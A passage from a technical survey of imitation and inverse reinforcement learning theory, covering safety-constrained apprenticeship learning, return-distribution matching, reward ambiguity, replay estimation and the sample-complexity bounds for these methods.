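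The calculation also fails if someone selects which runs to show. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* gives an example in an 8 × 8 grid, where an agent travels from one corner to the opposite one and moves at random 20% of the time. The expert's policy enters an unsafe region within 64 steps in 24.6% of runs, but none of the 10,000 demonstrations does. If the demonstrations were independent runs of this policy, the chance of that would be about 10⁻¹²²⁶, so they must be a selection of successful runs. The 3/m rule would wrongly put the expert's rate of unsafe runs below 0.03%.

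A learner trained on these demonstrations with the 2004 algorithm entered the unsafe region in 82.6% of runs. The reward it learned marked the goal but gave the unsafe cells about the same value as their neighbours. This does not contradict the 2004 theorem, which requires independent runs. But such selection is common in practice, since few experts will crash a vehicle to show what to avoid.

The paper's remedy is a separate safety constraint, which a program checks for every policy:

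1. The designer sets a limit p∗ on the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a given number of steps.
2. A model checker calculates this probability for each new policy from the transition probabilities.
3. If the policy meets the limit, it joins the collection of candidates. If not, another program finds a counterexample, a set of unsafe runs whose probabilities add up to more than p∗.
4. The learner chooses new weights, under which the expert should beat the candidates and the candidates should beat the counterexamples. It then plans for these weights and returns to step 2.

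A parameter between 0 and 1 balances the two aims in step 4. At 1, the learner ignores the counterexamples and runs the 2004 algorithm. After each unsafe policy, the parameter moves halfway towards the last value that produced a safe one, or towards 0 if there has been none. After each safe policy, it returns to 1. The search stops when a safe policy comes within ε of the expert's feature expectations, or when the parameter can hardly decrease any further. In the second case, the learner returns the safe policy closest to the expert.

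The result always meets the limit in the model, because the search starts from a safe policy and adds only safe ones to the collection. The performance guarantee is much weaker than in the 2004 theorem. The result is guaranteed only to be at least as close to the expert's feature expectations as the starting policy, which may just stay in the first cell. A stronger guarantee may be impossible, since an expert who breaks the limit may have feature expectations that no safe policy can approach.

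In the grid, the learned policy entered the unsafe region in 19.0% of runs when the limit was 20%, and in 4.2% when it was 5%. The paper also tested two standard control tasks, using 2,000 demonstrations for each, none of which contained a violation. In cart-pole, the learner balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps and must not let the pole tip too far while the cart is off-centre. In mountain-car, it drives a weak car up a hill within 66 steps and must observe speed limits near both edges.

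| Limit on violations | Cart-pole: violations | Steps balanced | Mountain-car: violations | Steps to the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2004 algorithm) | 49.1% | 165 | 69.2% | 54 |
| 60% | – | – | 43.4% | 57 |
| 40% | – | – | 29.3% | 61 |
| 30% | 17.2% | 121 | 18.9% | 64 |
| 20% | 17.2% | 122 | 4.9% | Not reached |
| 10% | 7.2% | 136 | – | – |
| 5% | 0.04% | 83 | – | – |
| Safest policy | 0% | 8 | 0% | Not reached |

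Moderate limits prevented many violations and reduced performance only modestly, while strict limits made the learner so cautious that it did the task badly or not at all. The mountain-car comparison is a little unfair to the 2004 algorithm, which had not come within ε of the expert after 50 iterations.

The model checker can be no more accurate than its transition probabilities. In both control tasks, the experimenters built the model from sampled data, and the violation rates in the table are probabilities in that model. Only the numbers of steps come from the simulators. The violations are also far from rare, and a limit of one in a million would require a model that is accurate about events that infrequent. The designer still has to name each kind of disaster in advance, and the method offers no protection against any that are left out.

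### The spread of returns

An expert who earns 50 in every run has the same expected return as a learner that earns 0 in half of its runs and 100 in the others. The difference could matter a great deal to a passenger or an investor. In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) look for a learner whose whole distribution of returns is close to the expert's. They consider runs of a fixed length H with undiscounted rewards between 0 and 1, and they measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The distance between the two distributions above is 50.

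If the Wasserstein distance is at most ε, the expected returns differ by at most ε and the variances by at most 4Hε. The average return over the worst fraction α of runs differs by at most ε/α. For this last bound to guarantee that the average over the worst 1% of runs is within 10 of the expert's, the Wasserstein distance must be at most 0.1.

Matching feature expectations does not achieve this, even with a separate feature for every combination of state, action and step. Lazzati and Metelli show this with a three-step process. At the second step, the agent receives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. At the third, it is always in the same state and chooses between actions with rewards of 0 and 1. The expert chooses the reward of 0 after receiving 1, and the reward of 1 after receiving 0, so its return is always 1.

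A learner whose choice depends only on the current state and step cannot reproduce this. If it chooses each action half the time, it visits every state and takes every action exactly as often as the expert does, and its expected return is also 1. But a quarter of its runs return 0 and a quarter return 2. Its Wasserstein distance from the expert is 0.5 whatever probabilities it uses.

To match the expert's distribution of returns, the learner needs to know how much reward it has collected so far, and Lazzati and Metelli prove that this is enough. If the learner takes each action as often as the expert does on average in the same state, at the same step and with the same running total, the two distributions are identical. To limit the number of possible totals, Lazzati and Metelli round each reward to a multiple of a small number θ, which introduces an error of at most Hθ.

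With |S| states and |A| actions, these numbers of demonstrations are enough for a Wasserstein distance of order ε with probability at least 1−δ, leaving out constants and further logarithms:

| What the learner knows | Demonstrations |
|---|---|
| The reward, but not the transition probabilities | \|S\| H⁶ (\|A\| + ln(1/δ)) ln(1/δ)/ε³ |
| The reward and the transition probabilities | H² ln(1/δ)/ε² |
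| The transition probabilities, but not the reward | \|S\| \|A\| H³ ln(1/δ)/ε² |

With full knowledge, the learner uses each demonstration only to calculate that demonstration's return, so the number of states does not matter, just as in the 2004 bound. The learner then uses linear programming to find the policy whose distribution of returns is closest to the observed one.

Apprenticeship learning corresponds to the third row, where the reward is unknown. The guarantee in this row covers all possible rewards at once, and the number of demonstrations again grows with the number of states. Achieving this guarantee also requires solving an optimisation problem over all policies, including those that depend on the entire history of a run. Lazzati and Metelli do not know whether anyone can compute even an approximate solution efficiently.

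These results depend on the choice of distance. Total variation, a stricter measure, is the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any set of returns. For one class of experts, Lazzati and Metelli prove that even (|S|−1)^(H−1) − 1 demonstrations leave an expected total variation of at least 1/(2e), about 0.18. With 11 states and a horizon of 10, that is just under a billion demonstrations. The bound holds for any learning algorithm, even one given the reward and the transition probabilities.

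The experts in this class take the same action until the last step, where their choice can depend on the whole path. If M paths are equally likely, M−1 demonstrations miss any given path with probability at least 1/e, and the learner can only guess the expert's last action on a path it has not seen.

The reward in this proof assigns a different power of ten to each combination of state, action and step, so every path has a different return. In the example with 11 states, if there are two actions, the rewards at the last step are no larger than 10⁻²²⁰. Two returns that differ by this little still count as different in total variation, but the difference barely affects the Wasserstein distance. The exponential bound therefore doesn't matter to someone who cares about the size of returns.

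In simulations with 50 small random processes and history-dependent experts, behaviour cloning reduced the Wasserstein distance from 0.099 with 20 demonstrations to 0.068 with 10,000. When the state also included the running total of rewards, the distance fell from 0.081 to 0.005. When the expert's choices depended only on the state and step, plain behaviour cloning was slightly better, at 0.003 with 10,000 demonstrations, because it had less to learn.

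In the third simulation, which had 300 states, behaviour cloning with the running total made almost no progress. After 10,000 demonstrations, its distribution of returns was still 0.166 away from the expert's, while the observed distribution was within 0.008. A learner that knows the transition probabilities and targets the observed distribution would be at most about twice that 0.008 away, although Lazzati and Metelli did not run that algorithm on the larger problem. They also used no human demonstrations, so how much human experts adjust their behaviour to past rewards remains open.

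### Many rewards for one behaviour

In the first highway example, the guessed reward penalised the right lane even though the driver preferred it. No number of demonstrations would have corrected this, because the same policy can be optimal under different rewards. Any constant reward, including 0, makes every policy optimal, and doubling all rewards leaves the best policy unchanged.

*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) describes the ambiguity geometrically. Let R be the vector of rewards for the n states. For each state i and each action a that the expert does not take there, the paper defines a vector F_ai. The product F_ai·R is the expected value of the next state after the expert's action minus the expected value after a, assuming the agent follows the expert's policy from then on. The expert's policy is optimal exactly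 when F_ai·R ≥ 0 for all i and a.

They distinguish three cases. If some reward satisfies all the inequalities strictly, then infinitely many do, because the inequalities still hold after a small enough change to the reward. If every solution satisfies at least one inequality only as an equality, the expert's action is never strictly the best. A tiny error in the estimated transition probabilities can then leave no solution, so no finite number of samples is enough. In the third case, R = 0 is the only solution. Strictly speaking, this can't occur, because any constant reward also satisfies all the inequalities, so the distinction makes sense only if one excludes constant rewards.

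Their guarantee applies to the first case. Suppose some reward with ‖R‖₁ = 1 satisfies every inequality with a margin of β, so that F_ai·R ≥ β. The learner estimates the transition probabilities, calculates F̂_ai from them and picks the reward R̂ with the smallest 1-norm for which every F̂_ai·R̂ is at least 1. If no entry of any F̂_ai is off by more than β/2, this reward works for the true process as well:

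1. Multiply the reward with margin β by 2/β. Its true margin becomes 2, and the estimation error lowers this by at most β/2 × 2/β = 1, so it satisfies the learner's constraints.
2. R̂ has the smallest 1-norm of all such rewards, so ‖R̂‖₁ is at most 2/β.
3. Going back from F̂_ai to F_ai changes F̂_ai·R̂ by at most 1, so F_ai·R̂ ≥ 0, and the expert's policy is optimal for R̂.

To get estimates this accurate with probability at least 1−δ, it is enough to have

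m ≥ 64/(αβ²) · ( ((n−1)γ + 1)/(1−γ)² )² · ln(4nk/δ)

samples, where k stands for the number of actions and not, as elsewhere, for the number of features. The process must be able to move from the start state to every state in one step with probability at least α. Komanduru and Honorio summarise the bound as O(n² log(nk)), which treats α, β and γ as constants. But n probabilities of at least α cannot add up to more than 1, so α is at most 1/n, and the full formula grows at least as fast as n³ log(nk).

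In one experiment, with five states, five actions, γ = 0.1 and β ≈ 0.0032, the method succeeded in nearly all of 30 random problems once the number of samples exceeded the level the theorem suggests. An older linear program by Ng and Russell did much worse. With all its constants included, and with α = 1/5 and δ = 0.05, the theorem's formula gives about 710 million samples for this small problem.

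Komanduru and Honorio collected these samples by taking random actions to see where they lead, not by watching demonstrations, and they assume that the learner already knows the expert's policy. Their bound therefore can't be compared with the 2004 bound. Their bound guarantees a reward that makes the expert optimal, but this reward may still be very different from the one the expert has in mind.

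Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid choosing among the compatible rewards and estimate the whole set. For runs of a fixed length H, every compatible reward has the form

r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s′) | s, a] − (a penalty, if the expert never takes a in s)

where h is the step and s′ the next state. One can choose any numbers for V_h(s), with V_{H+1} = 0, and any non-negative penalties, as long as the rewards stay between −1 and 1. The numbers V_h(s) then turn out to be the expert's expected future returns. Each action the expert takes earns exactly V_h(s) in expectation, and any other action earns that much minus the penalty.

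An estimate of the set is accurate to ε if every reward in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set that differs from it by at most ε for all states, actions and steps, and the other way round. Metelli and colleagues show that the number of samples required is of order

H³ |S| |A| (ln(1/δ) + |S|)/ε²

They prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case and that sampling every combination equally often is enough, up to logarithmic factors. But the constants in the two bounds are very different. For 100 states, four actions, H = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the lower bound is about 870 million samples and the upper bound is about 5 × 10¹⁴. The samples are again queries to a simulator that can start in any state, and the main results assume that the expert's policy is known.

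Metelli and colleagues also found that this kind of estimate can fail if rewards depend only on the state, as they do in Abbeel and Ng's setting. Suppose the expert's action leads to state X with probability 0.501 and to state Y otherwise, while the alternative leads to each with probability 0.5. The expert's choice then implies that X is worth at least as much as Y. If the learner estimates the first probability as 0.499, it reaches the opposite conclusion. The probability is off by only 0.002, but every reward in the estimated set now differs from a reward of 1 for X and −1 for Y by at least 1 in one of the two states. If rewards can also depend on the action, a small change in the action's reward can compensate for the error.

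### Why the guarantee does not transfer

The ambiguity matters most when the environment changes. Feature expectations depend on the transition probabilities as well as the policy, so two policies with the same feature expectations in one environment may have different ones in another. The theorems compare the learner with the expert only in the environment where the expert demonstrated the task.

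On the highway, the learner tosses a coin before each run to decide whether to keep right or overtake, which matches the driver's feature expectations of (1.25, 0.5). Suppose the driver overtakes only when a slower car is in the way. On an empty road, the driver always keeps right, which is worth 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 under the driver's weights of 0.6 for the right lane and −0.4 for tailgating. The learner still moves to the left lane and back in half of its runs, so its right-lane entry stays at 1.25 and its value is 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75. The value gap therefore rises from 0 to 0.15.

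A learner could instead keep the reward it found and plan again for the empty road. Metelli and colleagues give this kind of transfer as one reason to recover a reward. But their formula for compatible rewards contains the expected value of the next state, so a reward that explains the expert's behavior under one set of transition probabilities may not do so under another.

In the highway example, planning again with the guessed weights makes things worse. Those weights were −0.25 for the right lane and −0.2 for tailgating. On an empty road, the best policy for them leaves the right lane as soon as possible and never returns. Three in four runs start on the right, so the policy's right-lane entry is 0.75 and its true value is 0.45, half of what the driver would achieve.

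## The limits of plain averaging and a better estimator, 2020 to 2022

The Hoeffding-based guarantees also have a statistical weakness, which is easier to repair. They use the plain average over m recorded runs, whose error shrinks only as 1/√m. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers showed that plain averaging causes this slow rate. A learner that knows how its environment behaves can compute a better estimate from the same recordings, with an error that eventually shrinks as 1/m.

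### Visit frequencies as features

These results concern runs of a fixed length H without discounting. Every combination of step, state and action has its own feature, which is 1 when the agent takes action a in state s at step t, and 0 otherwise. The feature expectations of a policy are then its visit frequencies,

d_t(s, a) = P(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

and its value is the sum of d_t(s, a) r_t(s, a) over all steps, states and actions. Every reward is linear in these features, so there is no representation error. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and no return exceeds H. The Monte Carlo estimate of d_t(s, a) is the fraction of the m demonstrations in which the expert takes action a in state s at step t.

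In the earlier bounds, the absolute weights added up to at most 1, so the largest error in any one feature bounded the value gap. Here a reward can put a weight of 1 on every state, so many small errors can add up. The right measure of error at each step is therefore the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of frequencies. The value gap is at most the sum of these distances over the H steps.

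Most of the results also assume a deterministic expert, who takes one fixed action in each state at each step, so a single observation is enough to learn that action.

### Three worst-case rates

*Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) compares three learners. Behaviour cloning does not use the transition probabilities. A plain matcher picks the policy whose visit frequencies are closest to the average over the demonstrations. Replay estimation also matches visit frequencies, but to a better estimate than that average. The table shows the order of each learner's worst-case value gap, omitting constants and logarithms, and the resulting number for H = 100 and ten states. The largest possible gap is 100.

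| Learner | Worst-case value gap | m = 10,000 | m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | \|S\| H²/m | 10 | 0.1 |
| Matching the plain average | H √(\|S\|/m) | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| Replay estimation | \|S\| H^(3/2)/m | 1 | 0.01 |

Plain matching has a better guarantee than cloning at 10,000 demonstrations but a worse one at a million. The two rates cross at m = |S|H², which is 100,000 here. Replay estimation has the lowest rate in both columns. Under these formulas, reducing the gap from 1 to 0.1 takes ten times as many demonstrations for cloning and replay estimation, and a hundred times as many for plain matching.

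In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed that the cloning rate comes from counting the states that the demonstrations miss. Suppose the expert is in a certain state at a certain step with probability p. The probability that all m demonstrations miss that state at that step and a new run reaches it is p(1−p)ᵐ. This is at most about 0.37/m, because demonstrations rarely miss common states and new runs rarely reach uncommon ones. With |S| states, the chance that a new run reaches a missed state at any one step is at most about 0.37|S|/m, and the chance that it has done so by step t is at most t times that. In the worst case the learner earns no reward after its first mistake, so the loss adds up over the H steps to the order of |S|H²/m.

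Rajaraman and colleagues also constructed a process in which cloning does this badly. The right action earns a reward of 1 and draws the next state from the start distribution, while every wrong action leads to a state with no reward and no exit. Most states are so rare that, at a given step, each has about a 37% chance of appearing in none of the m demonstrations. No learner without the transition probabilities can beat the cloning rate on processes like this, even if it can consult the expert during m runs of its own.

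For plain matching, the argument resembles the proof of the 2004 bound. Estimating a frequency p by averaging over m runs has an error of about √(p/m). A deterministic expert uses at most |S| state-action pairs at each step, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality these errors sum to at most √(|S|/m), and the total variation distance is half that sum. The learner's policy is at least as close to the estimate as the expert's, so by the triangle inequality the two policies are at most twice that distance apart. Over H steps, the expected gap is at most H√(|S|/m).

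This bound grows with H, while the cloning bound grows with H², because a matcher can use the transition probabilities to recover from a mistake. If it reaches a state that no demonstration visited, it can choose the action most likely to lead back to states the expert visits, while a cloner has no basis for that choice without those probabilities.

### A learner that reproduces an accident

Rajaraman and colleagues conjectured in 2020 that plain matching could not achieve the faster 1/m rate, since a matcher may depart from the expert's action even in states where it has seen that action. Swamy and colleagues proved it with an example that needs only two states. In one of their drawings, an aircraft can fly in the open or among trees, and these can serve as the two states:

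- At the first step, the aircraft is among the trees with probability 1/√m and in the open otherwise.
- From the open, every action leads to either place with equal probability. Among the trees, one action does the same and the other stays there.
- From the second step on, the aircraft remains where it is and earns 1 per step in the open and 0 among the trees.

The expert never chooses to stay among the trees, so from the second step on it is in each place half the time. Its expected return is (H−1)/2.

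Let H = 100 and m = 10,000, so that 1% of runs start among the trees and the expert's expected return is 49.5. The number of demonstrations among the trees at the second step has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 50. Suppose that by chance it is 5,050. The estimated frequency of being among the trees is then 0.505 at each step from the second to the 100th.

A learner that copied the expert would have a frequency of 0.5 and miss the target at all 99 steps. But if it stays among the trees whenever it starts there, its frequency becomes

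0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.505

and matches the target at all of them. The only cost is a mismatch at the first step, where about 100 demonstrations show the expert taking the other action. In the sum of absolute differences, this adds at most 0.02, while the better match later saves 0.01 at each of 99 steps. The plain matcher therefore chooses to stay. It gives up 0.005 per step, or 0.495 in total, which is 1% of the expert's return, in order to reproduce an accident of sampling.

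In general, the learner loses (H−1)/(2√m) whenever the surplus among the trees is at least one standard deviation, which happens in about 16% of large samples. The printed proof requires a surplus of four standard deviations, which occurs only about three times in 100,000, but the same reasoning works with one if H is at least 4. The example also doesn't need a rare start. If half of all runs started among the trees, the learner would match a frequency of 0.505 by staying in only 2% of those runs, and it would lose just as much.

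This lower bound applies to learners that minimise the total variation distance to the plain average. The 2004 projection algorithm would fail in the same way if it used one feature for each state and step. It would also fail to detect a mismatch at the first step, because its features do not record actions.

Other learners do not have this problem. A learner that uses behavioral cloning has seen the expert's action among the trees about 100 times, so it copies that action and loses nothing. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) shows that a gap of order H log H/m is achievable in every process with two states. For H = 100 and m = 10,000, this is about 0.05.

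Training both a cloner and a matcher and keeping whichever does better does not guarantee the best of both methods. Swamy and colleagues show that both learners do badly on a process that begins with a coin toss between the two-state example and cloning's worst case.

### How replay estimation works

The demonstrations in the two-state example vary only because the environment is random. The expert does the same thing every time, and the learner already knows the odds of each transition. The 2004 algorithm uses these odds only for planning, not for estimating what the expert does.

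Replay estimation uses them for both. In a process with finitely many states and a deterministic expert, it works like this:

1. Split the demonstrations into two parts, D₁ and D₂.
2. Clone the expert from D₁. Call a state known at step t if some demonstration in D₁ visits it at that step.
3. Run the cloned policy many times in a simulator. Count the visits in each simulated run until it first reaches an unknown state, and discard the rest of the run.
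4. In each demonstration in D₂, count the visits from the first unknown state onwards, and discard everything before it.
5. Divide each count by its number of runs and add the two results. This gives the new estimate of each visit frequency.
6. Find the policy whose visit frequencies come closest to this estimate.

The split of the visits into two groups is exact for the expert:

d_t(s, a) = P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a, all states known up to t) + P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a, some state unknown up to t)

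As long as a run stays in known states, the cloned policy and the expert take the same actions, so the first probability is the same for both. The learner can estimate it to any desired accuracy by simulating more runs, which takes computing time but none of the expert's time. Only the second probability has to be estimated from the demonstrations.

Steps 2 and 4 must use different demonstrations. If the learner used the same demonstrations for both, none of them would reach an unknown state, and the second part of the estimate would always be zero.

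In the two-state example, D₁ contains 5,000 demonstrations, about 50 of which start among the trees. Both states are almost certain to be known at every step. When they are, the cloned policy makes all the right choices, the simulated frequencies approach 0.5, and D₂ contributes nothing. The estimate then no longer includes the surplus of 50 demonstrations that had been the reason to stay among the trees.

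When some states are unknown, some noise remains. By step t, the expert has reached an unknown state with a probability of order |S|t/m, and the frequencies that the learner still has to average add up to only this much. For H = 100, ten states and 10,000 demonstrations, it is at most about 7% at the last step. The same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as before now gives an error at step t of order

√(|S|/m) × √(|S|t/m) = |S|√t/m

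and summing over t = 1, …, H gives |S|H^(3/2)/m. One factor of 1/√m comes from averaging, as before, and the other comes from the shrinking share of runs that the learner has to average.

The worst-case gap of replay estimation therefore grows linearly with the number of states. Swamy and colleagues leave |S| out when they summarise the rate as H^(3/2)/m, but it appears in their theorem for finite processes. The full guarantee is the smaller of |S|H^(3/2)/m and H√(|S|/m), so with few demonstrations it is no better than the guarantee for plain matching. The two expressions are equal at m = |S|H, which is 1,000 demonstrations in the example. Swamy and colleagues say the improvement starts at around √H demonstrations, which would be ten, but this does not follow from their formulas.

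They also relate the three guarantees to each other:

gap(replay) ≲ gap(matching) × √(gap(cloning)/H)

With 10,000 demonstrations, this is 3.2 × √(10/100), or about 1. Replay estimation thus improves on plain matching whenever the guarantee for cloning is below the trivial value of H, even where cloning alone would do worse than matching.

### Mimic-MD and the limits for any learner

The idea goes back to Mimic-MD (for "minimum distance"), which Rajaraman and colleagues introduced in 2020. Mimic-MD also splits the demonstrations, but it requires the learner to take the expert's action in every state that appears in D₁. It then chooses actions in the remaining states so that the visits after the first state not in D₁ match those in D₂ as closely as possible. Replay estimation drops the requirement to copy the expert's actions and matches the complete improved estimate, so it can supply the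 target for almost any existing matching algorithm.

In 2020, it was unclear whether anyone could run Mimic-MD on long tasks, because its objective is a polynomial of degree H in the action probabilities. In 2021, Rajaraman and colleagues rewrote the problem as a convex program, which a computer can solve in time polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps.

Both papers also examine how well any learner could do if it knew the transition probabilities. The 2020 lower bound for this case is |S|H/m. Its proof uses a process in which the agent never leaves its start state, and only the expert's action earns a reward there. All but one of the start states have probability 1/(m+1). If a run begins in a state that no demonstration shows, the learner has to guess at every step and loses at least half of the H rewards on average. Knowing the transition probabilities does not help, because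 every action keeps the agent in the same state.

The 2021 lower bound is H^(3/2)/m, and it holds for as few as three states if m is at least 6H. The proof is easier to follow with four:

- State 1 is where almost all runs start. At each step, a run moves from there to state 2 with probability 1/m.
- In state 2, the expert chooses between state 3, which earns 1 at every later step, and state 4, which earns nothing. Its choice may be different at each step.
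- States 3 and 4 have no exits.

At each step, an average of about one of the m demonstrations is in state 2. At about 37% of the steps, no demonstration is in state 2, so the data don't show what the expert would choose there. Each of these unseen choices changes the chance of ending in state 3 by 1/m. If the choices are as unpredictable as coin tosses, they partly cancel, and their combined uncertainty after t steps is of order √t/m. Summed over the H steps of the run, this makes the expert's return uncertain by an amount of order H^(3/2)/m.

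Uncertainty about the expert's return limits how well any learner can imitate the expert. A learner with a small value gap for every reward r also has a small gap for the reward 1 − r, so its value can be neither much lower nor much higher than the expert's, and calculating the learner's return gives an estimate of the expert's. If the expert's return cannot be estimated accurately, then no learner can have a small gap for every reward.

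For H = 100 and m = 10,000, the hidden choices leave a standard deviation of about 0.02 in a return that could be as large as 100. The formula without its constant gives 0.1, because these rates describe growth and not exact sizes.

The two lower bounds show that the gap must grow at least linearly with |S| and at least as H^(3/2), but neither shows that it must grow as the product |S|H^(3/2). With ten states, H = 100 and 10,000 demonstrations, both lower bounds are 0.1, while the upper bound for Mimic-MD and replay estimation is 1. Another algorithm might therefore need fewer demonstrations in processes with many states.

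Assuming that the expert is optimal for the true reward can also narrow the gap. The theorems so far allow an expert who makes poor choices. In the four-state process, an optimal expert would always choose state 3, so one observed choice would reveal all the others. For this case, the 2021 paper gives an algorithm with a gap of order H log(mH)/m. If a process has three states and only its last step carries a reward, the gap falls to order 1/m, whatever the length of the run. Assuming an optimal expert does not improve the worst case for a learner that lacks the transition probabilities.

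An expert who chooses actions at random is harder to imitate, because one observation in a state doesn't show what the expert will do there next time. For such experts, the 2020 paper proves only a rate of |S|H² log(m)/m, even when the learner knows the transition probabilities.

### From known states to similar states

A robot's joint angles almost never repeat exactly, so the rule for finite processes would treat almost every state as unknown. Swamy and colleagues therefore give each state a weight between 0 and 1 for how far the learner can trust the cloned policy there. Their estimator multiplies the weights along each run, then weights a simulated visit by the product and a recorded visit by one minus the product.

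They prove a rate for experts who follow a linear rule, which means that at each step the expert takes the action with the highest score θ·φ(s, a), where φ now describes a state and an action by d features. The learner estimates θ from the demonstrations and trusts the cloned policy wherever its preferred action wins by a clear margin. If the true reward is also linear in known features, the value gap is of order

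d^(5/4) H^(3/2)/m

up to logarithms. The number of states has dropped out again, as in the 2004 bound, but the new rate requires a linear expert as well as a linear reward. It also requires the features of the expert's action to differ from those of other actions in every direction. Otherwise the demonstrations may not determine θ, even if they are enough to predict every action the expert takes.

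For the experiments, Swamy and colleagues needed a weight that works with neural networks. To compute their preferred version, they trained five cloned policies from different random starting values. The weight is close to 1 where all five agree, because the demonstrations probably determine the action there, and close to 0 where any two differ strongly. It correlated better than two other measures of uncertainty with an ideal weight computed by asking the expert.

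The tasks were a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper in the physics simulator PyBullet, with runs of about 1,000 steps. The learners had 6, 12 or 18 demonstrations. Replay estimation typically trained the cloned policy on all but two of them and added 100 simulated runs of that policy. It used all the demonstrations for the matching, not just the two held back, because this worked slightly better. Swamy and colleagues averaged the results over five training runs.

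- On the standard walker with 12 demonstrations, replay estimation nearly matched the expert with all four kinds of weight, while plain matching made little progress.
- With random noise in the walker's and the hopper's actions, replay estimation again did better than plain matching.
- With a tiny random change to the starting velocity, cloning got much worse, and both matching methods beat it.

The first result is surprising because the standard walker is almost deterministic, and replay estimation is supposed to remove randomness. Swamy and colleagues suggest that differences between start states leave enough variation for the simulated runs to average out.

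The theory does not predict any of these results. With H = 1,000 and 12 demonstrations, the worst-case gap of plain matching reaches its maximum of 1,000 at twelve states, and |S|H^(3/2)/m exceeds 1,000 with a single state. The experiments therefore support the idea behind replay estimation but do not test its rate. The size of the advantage is also uncertain. After publication, Swamy and colleagues tuned the plain matcher further and corrected errors in their code, which raised the matcher's scores on the noisy tasks and lowered replay estimation's. They report that replay estimation remained significantly better. Replay estimation also needs two settings for its weights, which they chose separately for each task.

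### When plain matching does better than its worst case

Ho and Ermon, who introduced a neural-network matching method in 2016, got much better results from plain matching. In simulated walking tasks with 1,000 steps, matchers came close to the expert after a single demonstration, and cloning did not. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) tried to explain why in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*. They note that the usual analysis first bounds the error of the estimate and then treats the errors at different steps as unrelated.

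In walking, they do. A robot that takes a wrong action may fall over, and once it has fallen it earns nothing for the rest of the run. Xu and colleagues study processes with this structure, in which wrong actions can lead to a bad state with no exit. For a learner that matches the plain average in total variation, they prove a value gap of order

min(1, √(|S|/m))

which does not depend on H. In a task of 1,000 steps, even one demonstration leaves a gap of order 1 out of a possible 1,000.

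The later steps of the demonstrations make this possible. If the robot falls in a state that no demonstration visited, it will be on the ground at every later step, where the expert never is, and its visit frequencies will be far from the estimate. The policy that best matches the estimate therefore keeps the robot upright, and the learner can recover the expert's action without having seen it. The last step has no later step to guide the choice, but a mistake there reduces the total reward by at most 1.

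Cloning's worst case has much the same structure, since every wrong action leads to a state with no reward and no exit. A cloner that enters this state earns no further reward, but a matcher can use the state to learn which actions to avoid.

The theorem of Xu and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the experiments of Swamy and colleagues, in which a plain matcher made little progress on a walking task with 12 demonstrations. The theorem concerns finite processes and a learner that finds the best match exactly, whereas training a neural network involves searching for that match. Swamy and colleagues found that their matcher needed careful tuning, so the search, rather than noise in the average, may have caused some of its poor performance.

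Xu and colleagues also show that the good rate cannot hold for every process. If the agent never leaves its start state, the H steps become H separate problems, and the worst-case gap of H√(|S|/m) is tight. Suppose that in such a process half of all runs start in state A, but only 49% of the demonstrations do. The learner cannot change how often it is in A, and the demonstrations account for only 49 of every 50 of its visits there. It can therefore take a wrong action in the other 2% of visits without making the match any worse. If it does so at every step, it can lose 0.01 per step. Replay estimation prevents this because half of the simulated runs start in A, so any wrong action there would make the match worse.

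## Learning without a known model of the environment

Replay estimation and the 2004 algorithm both need the transition probabilities. A learner that knows them can plan and compute its own feature expectations without collecting any data, so demonstrations are the only data counted in the theorems. Otherwise, the learner must also interact with the environment to find out how it responds to actions, and the data it needs includes both expert trajectories and these interactions.

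Researchers use the word "interaction" for three different activities:

- running the learner's own policies in the real environment;
- querying a simulator that can start in any state, take any action and return a random next state;
- asking the expert what to do in states that the learner has reached.

A simulator query uses only computing time, but a run on a real highway can end in a crash. Answering questions takes the expert's time, as giving demonstrations does.

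### Refitting the model after each failed policy

In *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2005) studied a learner that knows the reward but not the transition probabilities, the reverse of the setting in their 2004 paper. Standard methods deliberately steer the system into states for which they have little data. Abbeel and Ng thought this too dangerous for their autonomous helicopter. Their first crash happened when a human pilot explored the helicopter's limits by pushing the sticks to their extremes, and the rotor head broke apart in mid-air.

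Their learner never explores on purpose:

1. The teacher performs the task many times, and the learner records the states, the actions and the average return.
2. The learner estimates the transition probabilities from all runs recorded so far and finds a nearly optimal policy for this model.
3. It runs the policy in the real environment. If the average return is at most α/2 below the teacher's, it stops. Otherwise it adds the new runs to its data and goes back to step 2.

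The proof uses a lemma about inaccurate models. Suppose the estimated next-state probabilities are within ε of the true ones, in total variation, for some set of state-action pairs, and a policy leaves this set in at most a fraction η of its runs. With H steps and rewards between 0 and R_max, the model's value for the policy is then off by at most

H²εR_max + ηHR_max

H appears squared because the model can go wrong at any of the H steps, and each error can affect up to H rewards.

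The demonstrations make the model accurate wherever the teacher often goes, so its estimate of the value of the teacher's policy is always approximately correct. The learner's policy is nearly optimal in the model, so the model predicts that this policy will do about as well as the teacher's or better. If the learner's policy does clearly worse in reality, the lemma implies that it often visits state-action pairs where the model is inaccurate. Those visits supply the missing data, and the number of pairs is finite, so the learner can fail only a limited number of times.

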